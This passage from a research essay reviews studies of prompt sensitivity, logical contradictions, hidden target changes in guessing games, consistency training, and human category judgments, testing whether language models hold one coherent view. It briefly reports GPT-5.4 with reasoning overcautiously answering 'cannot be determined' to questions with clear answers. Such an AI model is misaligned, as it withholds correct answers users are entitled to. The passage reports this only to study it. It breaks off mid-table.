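Here n is the number of questions, and G(pᵢ(xₖ)) is the model's answer to question xₖ under version pᵢ of the prompt. The bracket is 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they match, so the maximum is 1 for any question where at least two answers differ.

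As an invented example, a model has to classify four living things as animals or plants, and a researcher puts each question in three ways:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral | plant | animal | animal | animal |
| Sponge | animal | plant | animal | animal |
| Sundew | plant | plant | animal | plant |
| Oak | plant | plant | plant | plant |

Three of the model's four answers change with the wording, so the ambiguity is 75 per cent. Accuracy alone does not show this, because the model scores 75 per cent on every version.

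Ambiguity rises with the number of versions of a prompt, because one differing answer is enough to make a question count as ambiguous. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95 per cent of the time, independently for each version. With 20 versions, the probability that all the answers match is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the expected ambiguity is about 64 per cent even though the model rarely departs from its usual answer.

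Self-consistency avoids this problem. It is the probability that two randomly chosen versions give the same answer to a question. The score is 1/3 for coral, because only one of the three pairs of versions agrees, and 1 for oak, because every pair agrees.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance in whether answers are correct into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from changes in the prompt. In the example, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/16. The part that comes from changes in the prompt is the average variance within each question, which is 1/6, or 8/9 of the total. The model's mistakes therefore depend much more on the prompt than on which question it is answering.

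### Formatting and the scoring objection

The best-known early result comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only formatting details, such as the separator after a label or whether the label was in capitals, in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They measured the spread, which is the model's accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst.

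With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted in larger models, with extra examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions. GPT-3.5, the model Köhler and Neuhaus questioned, had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats and a maximum of 56. No format was reliably good or bad, since one that helped one model often didn't help another.

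An ideal predictor would ignore such details, so differences between training authors can hardly explain these swings.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Researchers often compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, as Sclar and colleagues mainly did, or search its output for an exact string. A model that is about to answer in a full sentence may give very little probability to any single option letter, so the comparison can pick the wrong option even when the full answer would be right. String matching can reject a correct answer that uses a synonym.

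Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual methods, then had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Accuracy sometimes varied far less across templates under the second method. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy for Google's Gemma-2 fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Rankings of the models also became much more stable.

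This is strong evidence that some of the most dramatic figures are wrong, but it is mainly about accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 sampled questions per benchmark. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers from the 12 templates were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27 per cent, whether the model was right depended on the template, even with human markers.

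The agreement figure also counts different wrong answers as matching, so a model that gave a different wrong year under every template would count as perfectly consistent. The figure was highest, at 88 per cent, for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that this model usually gets wrong.

### Steady accuracy, changing answers

Later work avoids most of the scoring problem by checking the meaning of free-form answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, without randomness in token selection. They used automatic checks to discard paraphrases that might have changed the meaning. Human reviewers then examined about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed in 92 to 98 per cent of cases that both questions had exactly the same meaning.

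Rewording the questions usually changed accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points. But depending on the model and benchmark, up to 47 per cent of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 got 52.3 per cent right with the original wording and averaged 51.0 per cent across all wordings, though its results differed between wordings for 31 per cent of the questions.

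These figures don't directly measure contradictions, because Faghih and colleagues marked each factual answer only as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer and a refusal therefore count as a conflict, while two different wrong answers count as agreement. Models often answered at least one version correctly after failing on others, which suggests that they had learned the fact but did not reliably produce it.

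Ganesh and colleagues compared the models' actual choices and not only whether they were correct. They tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they made 50 versions of the prompt by changing the examples in it or their order, 20 by shuffling the options, or 10 by paraphrasing. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions with shuffled options, two of Meta's models had almost the same accuracy:

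| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation across versions | Answers that change (ambiguity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 0.42 points | 60.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 0.23 points | 31.0% |

The 60.5 per cent figure counts an answer as changed if any one of 20 versions changed it, so it doesn't mean that Llama 2 reversed most of its answers each time someone shuffled the options. The scoring objection also applies, because Ganesh and colleagues took the option with the best probability score as the model's choice. But they tested both models with the same versions and scoring, so the gap between the models probably reflects a real difference in stability.

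The results show two kinds of error. On the medical questions, many answers changed from one option to another, especially when the options were numbers. On TruthfulQA, most errors stayed the same in every version of the prompt. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers shuffled the answer options for one benchmark and the examples in the prompt for the other. Still, a model that guesses can get the same score as one that has learned a popular mistake, and only the learned mistake looks something like a view.

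### Measuring support across contexts

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, start from the assumption that a model is a mixture of views, each with a probability. A view here is an assignment of true or false to basic statements. How far the model supports the step from a prompt f to a response g is then

P(f ⊨ g) = 1 − ΣP(v), over all views v in which f is true and g is false

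If the views on which a glacier is not an object have a total probability of 0.3, and the prompt rules none of them out, the support for "object" is 0.7.

No one can list a model's views and read off their probabilities, so Wu and colleagues measure something simpler. They put a neutral sentence on a related topic before the question. For example, before asking which record a singer released in 2019, they add that an artist might release one in any year of their career. They then compare the spread of answers with and without such sentences:

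C3 = 1 − D(answers to the plain question, answers with added context)

C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency, and D is a distance between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on six benchmarks and another ten models on one of those benchmarks, a set of statistics questions. For each question, they collected 30 answers without added context and 30 with it.

Answers with a high C3 were more likely to be correct. On a set of arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher C3 than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 per cent of the time. The same comparison using agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt gave 86 per cent. On the statistics questions, the figures were only 60 per cent for C3 and 58 per cent for agreement, where guessing would give 50. Newer models tended to have higher C3 on these questions.

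C3 is less useful for testing the coherence claim. A model that answers "object" seven times in ten, with or without the added sentence, gets a perfect score because the two distributions are the same. A stable mixture of conflicting views therefore scores as well as a single view. The experiment doesn't confirm the mixture assumption either, since a model that expressed a single view unreliably could produce similar results. Some answers were also consistently wrong.

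### Ontology terms and frequency on the web

Few studies have measured how the wording of a prompt affects a model's answers about ontologies. *Automatic Ontology Term Typing by LLMs* (Bhattacharya, de Boer and Sosnovsky) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an ontology of wines with 76 classes and a newer one about digital evidence with 434. The model was given the names of things and a list of classes, and asked which classes each thing belonged to. Different versions of the prompt presented it as an expert in ontologies, in the topic, in both or in neither.

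Their main score measures how many of the classes that really apply appear at the top of the model's list:

| Role in the prompt | Wines | Digital evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Ontology expert | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Topic expert | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.30 |

Changing the role that the prompt gave the model moved its score by less than 0.08 in either ontology. Telling the model that it was a wine expert made it slightly worse at classifying wines. The gap between the two ontologies was much larger, at least 0.43. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that popularity helps explain this gap, but the wine ontology is also smaller and simpler. Their scores measure accuracy, so they don't show how many individual classifications changed. An expert role may also change what a user is asking for, so the experiment doesn't test rewording alone.

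In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly, though on a much narrower task. They gave models the name of a concept and asked for its identifier in a published ontology. In the Gene Ontology, for instance, "kidney development" is GO:0001822. No one can work out the number from the name, so a correct answer means the model has learned the pair. GPT-4 got 13 per cent of the Gene Ontology identifiers right and GPT-3.5 got 6 per cent.

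The researchers counted how many web pages contained each name together with its identifier and sorted the pairs into 50 groups by frequency. Accuracy rose with frequency almost without exception, with a rank correlation of 0.99 for GPT-3.5. They then asked for 1,000 of the identifiers repeatedly and calculated

prediction invariance = 1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1)

where M is the number of prompts and U is the number of different answers. If a model gives two different identifiers across five languages, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

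When the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times at temperature zero, GPT-3.5 nearly always gave the same identifier, even for the rarest group, where every answer was wrong. Repeating a prompt at temperature zero therefore reveals little about what a model has learned. Changing the temperature or translating the prompt into another language was more revealing, because GPT-3.5's answers then varied for rare identifiers but stayed the same for common ones. Across the groups, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.95 when the temperature changed and 0.85 when the language changed.

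These answers may be stable because the sources agree, rather than because the pairs are common. Nearly every page that gives an identifier for "kidney development" presumably gives the same one, so a common pair also has many agreeing sources. The mixture account predicts stability only when sources agree, so an ideal model would remain divided on whether viruses are alive, however many pages it had seen. Bombieri and colleagues did not test this, and identifiers can't be used to separate the effects of frequency and agreement because there is no dispute about them.

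A popular mistake gives some support to this explanation. Ganesh and colleagues asked Llama3-8B-Instruct who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the American civil rights movement. It consistently answered Rosa Parks, though Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. They suspect that the model picked up the more popular version of the story. If so, agreement among sources made the answer stable even though it was wrong. ChatGPT's stable answers about monkeys and hammers may likewise reflect agreement among the authors it was trained on, but a stable answer about glaciers would need another explanation.

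### The strongest recent models

Models newer than GPT-3.5 are steadier in some ways. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) found in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to rephrased opinion questions than DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They attribute the difference more to how developers train models to reason and behave than to model size.

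Romanou and colleagues tested stronger models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the prompts in ways that did not affect the correct answer. In the worst case, typos and similar damage to words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it may do better at its usual settings. Across all the models tested, changes to the prompt accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers were correct. They call this an upper limit because they ran each prompt once and couldn't fully separate its effect from chance.

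Tests of newer models on moral choices found less variation. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. With so few pairs, the true rates of agreement could be quite different.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 rewritten prompts, including one in which rain falls on an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Rewriting the prompts made no statistically reliable difference to how often four models put the living subject first. But this overall rate could stay the same while individual choices changed in both directions.

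*Position* (2026) reports that leading models still often give different outputs when only the phrasing changes. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models depend less on carefully written examples, but phrasing, the structure of the conversation and the requested output format can still affect their responses. None of these tests involved sorting things into top-level categories.

### How much this counts against a single view

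For the models tested, the experiments rule out the strictest version of the coherence claim, which is that every answer comes from one consistent view. Few people would meet that standard either. A more reasonable version is that a model has one view and sometimes expresses it badly. Whether prompt sensitivity counts against this version depends on what caused the answer to change.

Changes in a model's answers caused by typos, blank lines or the order of options are weak evidence that it lacks a settled view. They show that the model processes its prompts imperfectly, which could happen whether or not it had one, just as a person with firm opinions can misread a garbled question.

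Ignorance is another explanation. The identifiers that varied most were those that rarely appear on the web, and a model that has never learned an answer has to produce something. But a lack of text is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's answers about shadows and glaciers, which are familiar things. One way to tell ignorance from disagreement is to see which answers appear. A model that is guessing should produce answers that no author gave, such as invented identifiers. A model that has learned conflicting views should keep returning to the few answers that its authors actually gave. (This doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, where a guess always matches someone.)

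The changes most damaging to the coherence claim would come from prompts that suggest a different kind of author, such as a question about viruses in a virologist's vocabulary. If the answers changed with the vocabulary but stayed consistent within each vocabulary, the model's text would reflect several views rather than one view expressed badly. Studies of paraphrasing mostly avoid such prompts because their designers try to remove anything that might change a question's meaning, so the error rates they report are weak evidence about this kind of prompt dependence.

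Prompt dependence is therefore moderate evidence against one combined view. It doesn't support Köhler and Neuhaus's stronger conclusion that the parameters contain no implicit conceptualisation, since many answers stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Perfect stability wouldn't establish the coherence claim either, because a model that gave the majority's contradictory answers about shadows under every wording would get a perfect score on every measure of prompt sensitivity.

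## Logical contradictions between answers

A model could give the same answer to every rewording of a question and still give contradictory answers to different questions. To find such contradictions, a researcher has to ask questions whose answers constrain one another. For example, a researcher could ask whether a glacier is an object, whether it is an occurrence, and whether anything is both. The answers "yes", "yes" and "no" would contradict one another.

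### Five tests of consistency

Most experiments use some of these relations:

- **Negation.** If a shadow is concrete, it is false that a shadow is not concrete.
- **Symmetry.** If a statue is a different thing from its clay, the clay is a different thing from the statue.
- **Transitivity of "is a kind of".** If a kickflip is a kind of action and an action is a kind of occurrence, a kickflip is a kind of occurrence.
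- **Inheritance of properties.** If every concrete thing has a location and a stone is a concrete thing, a stone has a location.
- **Disjoint categories.** If nothing is both an object and an occurrence, a glacier is at most one of them.

Disagreement among training authors can't explain every contradiction. If every author is consistent and the questions don't shift the authors' weights, an ideal model at a temperature of zero can contradict itself over three disputed statements, as with the shadow authors, but not over two, because any two majorities share at least one author. At a temperature of 1, the model can contradict itself over two statements. For example, if 70 per cent of the text treats glaciers as objects and 30 per cent treats them as occurrences, and a user asks about each category in a separate conversation, the model answers yes to both 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of the time.

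### Computing a contradiction rate

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues tested a question-answering model called Macaw on facts about 85 animals and plants. They had 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". In *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), the contradiction rate is

τ = number of rules the model breaks / number of rules that apply

A rule applies if the model accepts its "if" part. The model breaks the rule if it then rejects the "then" part. Suppose a model says that a glacier is an object, is an occurrence, has mass and is not abstract:

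| Rule | Applies? | Broken? |
|---|---|---|
| If it is an object, it is not an occurrence | yes | yes |
| If it is an occurrence, it is not an object | yes | yes |
| If it is an object, it has mass | yes | no |
| If it is abstract, it has no mass | no | – |

The share of applicable rules broken is 2/3, although there is only one real conflict, because Kassner and colleagues write "nothing is both" as two rules. A model that answered no to every question would break none of these rules, since none would apply. Macaw, by contrast, accepted nearly all the true statements but also many false ones, including that a poodle is a bathroom, and it broke about 28 per cent of the rules that applied.

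Someone answering by coin toss would break half the rules that applied. Other measures also count a rule as satisfied when its "if" part is false, and then coin tosses satisfy a simple if-then rule three times in four. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this with

ρ = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s is the probability that the model's predictions satisfy the rule and s₀ is the probability by chance. A score of 85 per cent on an if-then rule becomes (0.85 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.4.

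### Ruling out ambiguous words

Two answers contradict each other only if the words mean the same in both, which was already a difficulty with ChatGPT's answers about flags. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann, for example, distinguish six senses of "part of", including the relation of a pedal to a bike and that of a ship to a fleet. A rudder is part of a ship and a ship is part of a fleet, but it would be odd to call the rudder part of the fleet. The sense of "part of" changes between the first two statements, so the example doesn't violate transitivity. Kassner and colleagues avoided some of these problems by leaving out ambiguous words such as "bat".

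"Is a kind of" is harder to handle because it has no quantifier such as "all" or "some". In *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982), people accepted general statements such as "a chair is a kind of furniture" while also accepting counterexamples. Hampton concludes that people take such a statement to mean that chairs are typically furniture, not that all of them are. On that reading, someone can say without contradiction that a car seat is a chair, that chairs are furniture and that a car seat isn't furniture. A fair test of transitivity therefore has to use explicitly universal statements, such as "every chair is furniture".

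### Questions built from a concept hierarchy

Uceda-Sosa, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, tested a small conceptualisation directly. They took a hierarchy of medical specialists from Wikidata, in which, for example, a paediatric surgeon is a surgeon and a surgeon is a medical specialist. A program then turned the hierarchy into 119 clusters of yes-or-no questions:

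| What the cluster tests | Clusters | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link in the hierarchy | 15 | Is every surgeon a medical specialist? | yes |
| The same link reversed | 15 | Is every medical specialist a surgeon? | no |
| Two unlinked kinds | 66 | Is a surgeon a hypnotherapist? | no |
| A chain of links | 12 | Is an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon a medical specialist? | yes |
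| An inherited property | 11 | Is surgery the field of a paediatric surgeon? | yes |

Uceda-Sosa and colleagues asked most questions in four phrasings. They counted a cluster of phrasings as inconsistent if a model answered yes to some and no to others. If every answer was wrong, they counted the cluster as missing knowledge, which was rare.

Across the nine open models tested, the share of inconsistent clusters ranged from 9 per cent for Mistral 7B to 41 per cent for Google's Flan-T5-XL. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Llama 2 had 27 per cent with 70 billion parameters and 16 per cent with 13 billion. Adding correct statements to the prompt, such as "every orthopaedic surgeon is a surgeon", reduced the shares to between 5 and 14 per cent.

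These rates count clusters with mixed answers, so they can be higher than the share of wrong answers. A model that got 5 per cent of questions wrong at random would give mixed answers in about 19 per cent of clusters with four questions. Some of the answers counted as inconsistent were reasonable. One model said that an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon might work in infection control, though not as a main occupation. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues agree that this is technically correct, but counted it as inconsistent because the model answered similar questions with a plain no.

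Inheritance had the worst results. It had only 11 clusters, and every model was inconsistent on at least four of them (36 per cent). Seven of the nine models failed exactly four. The questions may partly explain this, since the most natural answer when asked for an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon's field is orthopaedic paediatric surgery.

### Dates, places and family trees

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the ambiguity by asking about order. They asked 12 models which came earlier in each pair from sets of 20 people or works. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no set of dates can make all three answers true.

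To score a model, Lin and colleagues arranged the items in an order that fitted most of its answers, then counted the answers that went the other way. They divided this count by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, which is 190 for 20 items. The models answered about each pair in both directions, so a score of 10 per cent means that about 5 per cent of the answers conflicted with the order. (Finding the best possible order is too slow in general, so the scores are upper estimates.)

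They also gave the models ten facts about a family of 11 people and asked for all the other relationships. These scores are simply error rates:

| Model | Recent people | Ancient people | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.7% | 14.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.0% | 25.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.0% | 57.1% | 8.8% |

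The best models contradicted themselves much less about people like Steve Jobs than about people like Wace, a medieval Norman writer. They had presumably learned when Jobs lived but had to guess about Wace, and separate guesses about pairs of people may not fit a single chronological order. A model can therefore contradict itself because it lacks information, even when authors agree. The models also made mistakes about the family tree, which didn't depend on what they had learned about real people. DeepSeek-R1 made the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother, which breaks the rule that no one can be both a male and a female relative.

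### A secret target that changes

An absence of contradictions can also be misleading. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions. The first model secretly chose one of ten numbers or named things, and a second model tried to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers asked the first model what it had chosen, but did so in a copy of the conversation so that the original game continued without that question.

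An open contradiction, where a model's answers in a guessing game conflict with one another, is different from a hidden change of target. For example, a model might start with a polar bear and switch to a panda after giving answers that are true of both. The other player would see nothing wrong.

When GPT-4o played with named things, it never openly contradicted itself, but it changed its target in 23 per cent of turns and at least once in every game. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its target in 38 per cent of turns and contradicted itself in 41 per cent of games. With reasoning turned on, those figures fell to 27 and 7 per cent. In the number game, reasoning reduced DeepSeek's open contradictions from 81 to 29 per cent of games but increased its hidden changes of target from 38 to 54 per cent of turns.

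The temperature was zero except for some of the reasoning models, so random sampling explains few of these changes. A simpler explanation is that the conversation never stated the target, so the model had to produce one from the text each time. In the mixture account, too, several targets are possible at the start and each answer narrows them down, so a conversation can stay consistent without the model having chosen one in advance. The question in the copied conversation may also have influenced the results, since asking for a number from a list is an artificial way to find out what a model would have said next.

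### Whether contradictions have become rarer

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 350 families of five questions. Each family starts with an easy question, such as whether cats are mammals, and adds four versions that change its logical form, for instance by negating it twice. A model passes only if it answers all five correctly:

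| Model | Original question correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4's overall pass rate was about the same with and without reasoning, but the results for two groups of questions changed greatly. With reasoning, the share of families it passed rose from 50 to 94 per cent on questions with stacked negations and fell from 92 to 20 per cent on questions about "all" and "some". The fall occurred because it kept answering "cannot be determined" when the answer was clear. These answers are wrong, but they show excessive caution rather than a contradiction between yes and no. Excluding the "all" and "some" questions, reasoning raised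 the pass rate from 86 to 98 per cent.

Contradictions on elementary logic have become rarer, at least in models trained to reason before answering. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger size and reasoning both made answers to paraphrases more stable, though considerable instability remained.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step is less effective. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate by only 1.4 percentage points. In *ChaosBench-Logic* (2026), which tests reasoning about chaotic systems, step-by-step prompting made models less accurate and less coherent across a dialogue. These systems follow exact rules but look random, and some models called the same system both random and deterministic. Models could make this worse in their written reasoning by treating "random-looking" as "random".

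The trend also doesn't clearly extend to models trained only to predict text. Richardson and colleagues found that these models did poorly on negation and disjoint categories, and that larger ones satisfied some constraints less often than smaller ones. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from later training and from reasoning while answering. If so, the improvement only weakly supports the coherence claim.

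None of these studies used the same test on successive generations of models, so the size of the trend is uncertain. Gu and Chen ran their tests in April 2026 and don't cover models released later that year. Most of the questions also have agreed answers, and a model that reliably handles double negatives about cats might still contradict itself on a disputed question, such as whether shadows are concrete objects.

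### Solving for the most consistent answers

One way to repair contradictions between a model's answers is to change as few answers as possible. Kassner and colleagues gave each answer a weight based on the model's confidence, and gave each rule a weight too. They then used a weighted MaxSAT solver to look for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty for changed answers and broken rules.

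In Macaw's answers, for instance, a pine is a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose the model's confidence in these answers was 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and that the rules "every tree is a plant" and "nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate" each have a weight of 1. Keeping all three answers breaks the second rule, for a penalty of 1. Rejecting "plant" carries a penalty of 0.9 and also breaks the first rule, for a total of 1.9. Rejecting "vertebrate" carries a penalty of only 0.6, so the solver rejects that answer.

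This method raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5 to 96 per cent, and the accuracy score from 69 to 86. The solver also introduced mistakes. For example, Macaw's answer that a rat is not a cat was correct, but the solver reversed it because rats have tails and catch mice.

The consistent set of answers comes partly from the method. Kassner and colleagues supplied the rules, mostly from existing databases, so the result reflects their view of which categories exclude each other. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses another model to judge which answers are compatible, then searches for the best combination. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) takes its rules from what the model itself accepts. But after the solver changes some answers, the method discards every rule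 that still conflicts with them, so the remaining answers and rules are necessarily consistent.

Lin and colleagues removed contradictions from models' answers about which American states lie further north or east, then drew a map from each repaired set. GPT-4o's map resembled the real one, while Qwen2-7B's was just as consistent but had its states scattered almost at random. In a separate test, they reversed some of the true answers, and a repair method recovered nearly the whole order of the states when few answers were reversed.

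The number of answers a solver changes to remove contradictions is therefore more informative than the repaired set. If it changes two answers in a hundred, nearly all of the consistent view was already in the original answers, but if it changes 40, much of that view came from the solver and its rules.

### Training models to be consistent

Another approach is to train the model on pairs of answers. *Position* proposes a function φ that is 0 if two answers fit together and −1 if they conflict. Training then maximises

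L(θ) + λE[φ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the ordinary training objective, written so that higher is better, and λ sets how much consistency matters. The ordinary objective is necessary because a model could otherwise avoid contradictions by never committing itself. A model that answered "it depends" to every question about glaciers would be perfectly consistent and useless.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a related method, LoCo-LMs, which makes a model's answers more likely to obey a given set of logical rules. The effect may not extend far beyond the training examples. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) concerns models that judge whether something complies with a set of rules. Training them to imitate consistent judgments generalised poorly to new scenarios, so the researchers rewarded consistency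 directly instead.

Consistency training can resolve a contradiction by changing either answer. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its stated rules predict its behavior. If its stated rule is to refuse a request but it complies, training can make it refuse or make the rule more lenient. Similarly, a model that calls flags both physical and abstract could become consistent by changing its answer about flags or by allowing the categories to overlap.

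Training can also reduce one kind of inconsistency while leaving another largely in place. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model in two ways on the number game. When trained to keep the same target, the model changed it in 14 per cent of turns, down from 37 per cent, but still contradicted itself in every game. When trained only on its answers to the question about the target, taken from games without contradictions, the model openly contradicted itself in fewer games (14 per cent) but still changed the target in 32 per cent of turns.

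### Contradictions in people

People also give conflicting answers about categories. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two sessions. They were consistent about whether a chair or a cucumber is furniture, but often changed their minds about borderline items such as bookends.

Hampton's experiments measured failures of transitivity. In one, 20 students judged whether various objects were beds, chairs, lamps, shelves or cases, and whether they were furniture. Among answers from students who had agreed that the narrower category was a kind of furniture, such as "a chair is furniture", 22 per cent put an object in the narrower category but not in furniture. In a second experiment with eight general categories, including furniture, tools, plants and sports, the rate was 21 per cent.

 

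Hampton also checked for ambiguity. If a word such as "lamp" had changed its sense, students who avoided the conflict should have rejected the object from both categories. About half of them accepted it in both, so ambiguity can explain at most about half of the disputed items.

Hampton chose the objects to produce conflicts, so these figures don't show that people contradict themselves in a fifth of their judgments. The figures also depend on reading "is a kind of" as a claim about every case, but people still sometimes contradict themselves when the wording is explicit. *The inverse conjunction fallacy* (Jonsson and Hampton, 2006) reports that people often accepted that all sofas have a property but not that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do. This is a failure of inheritance, like those in the questions about surgeons.

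None of these researchers asked people and models the same questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable. They do undermine the assumption that each training author is consistent. If many authors write that chairs are furniture and that a car seat is a chair, but would deny that a car seat is furniture, a model that learned their views perfectly would repeat the conflict. Hampton's students mostly gave their conflicting answers about the same objects. If a model gave conflicting answers about those objects too, it would probably have learned the conflicts from people, whereas conflicts elsewhere would suggest errors of its own.

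## Whether a model's concepts keep the same structure from task to task

A model could avoid contradicting itself and still have no settled conceptualisation, or way of dividing up the world. A conceptualisation should show in many kinds of behaviour. Someone who thinks a tortoise is much more like a turtle than like a chisel should show this when listing a tortoise's features, when choosing which of two things it resembles more, and when rating the resemblance on a scale. If the same conceptualisation guides all three tasks, each should reveal roughly the same arrangement of concepts. Researchers can check this in both people and models because they need only the answers to the tasks.

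### From answers to a map

Psychologists often study how people organise a subject by asking them how similar things are. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a researcher collects similarity judgments about every pair in a set, then uses multidimensional scaling to place the items as points, with dissimilar items further apart. People's judgments about colours produce the colour wheel.

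GPT-4's judgments about colours produced a similar pattern. For musical notes, judgments from both people and models produced a spiral, because two notes seem less alike as they move apart in pitch but more alike again when they are an octave apart. The models had learned almost entirely from text, so they presumably got these arrangements from authors who could see and hear, as the origin claim predicts.

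Ku and colleagues also mention an old objection from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued that people's similarity judgments break the rules that distances obey, such as the rule that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. A map that represents similarity as distance therefore simplifies even people's judgments.

### Thirty tools and reptiles

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) mapped 30 concepts in three ways. Half the concepts were tools, such as a hammer and an anvil, and half were reptiles or amphibians, such as a cobra and a toad.

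The first map came from an existing Belgian study in which about 1,000 Dutch speakers listed features of various things. Four raters then judged which features applied to which things. Two things are close on this map if they share most of their features. Suppose a cobra has scales, a long body and venom, and a snake has only scales and a long body. The distance between them is then 1 − 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.18. If a cobra and a hammer have no features in common, the distance between them is 1.

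For the second map, 18 online workers in the United States saw a word and chose which of two others was closer to it in meaning. An algorithm then arranged the concepts so that the chosen word was usually the nearer of the two. For the third map, ten workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7.

Two maps of the same towns can look different just because one is upside down or drawn to a larger scale, so Suresh and colleagues compared maps using the squared Procrustes correlation. This method turns, shifts and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible. The score is the share of the variation in one map's distances that the other map accounts for, so identical arrangements score 1.

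The human map from feature lists scored 0.96 against the map from triplet choices and 0.84 against the map from ratings. The triplet and ratings maps, both American, scored 0.72 against each other. The feature lists came from another country and language, yet their map agreed with each American map better than the American maps agreed with each other.

Each of these maps pools the answers of many people. The scores don't show that one person would produce the same map three times, because pooling cancels out individual quirks. But they do show that many people's views of everyday objects can combine into one stable structure, which a model could have learned from their writing. (Contested categories are different, because there may be no consensus to learn.)

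The choice of concepts also made agreement easier. Of the 435 pairs, 225 consist of one tool and one reptile or amphibian, so a map that separated only these two groups would account for much of the variation. The human maps from triplets and ratings showed little structure within either group. The study is therefore good evidence that people consistently separate animals from tools, much as ChatGPT separated the monkey from the hammer, but weaker evidence about finer distinctions.

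### The same tasks for GPT-3

Suresh and colleagues then gave the three tasks to GPT-3. For the feature lists, they asked it five times for the features of each thing, which produced 580 different features. They then asked whether each of the 30 things had each feature, for example whether alligators are ectothermic (cold-blooded). These are the scores for GPT-3's maps against the human ones:

| GPT-3's map | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human ratings |
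|---|---|---|---|
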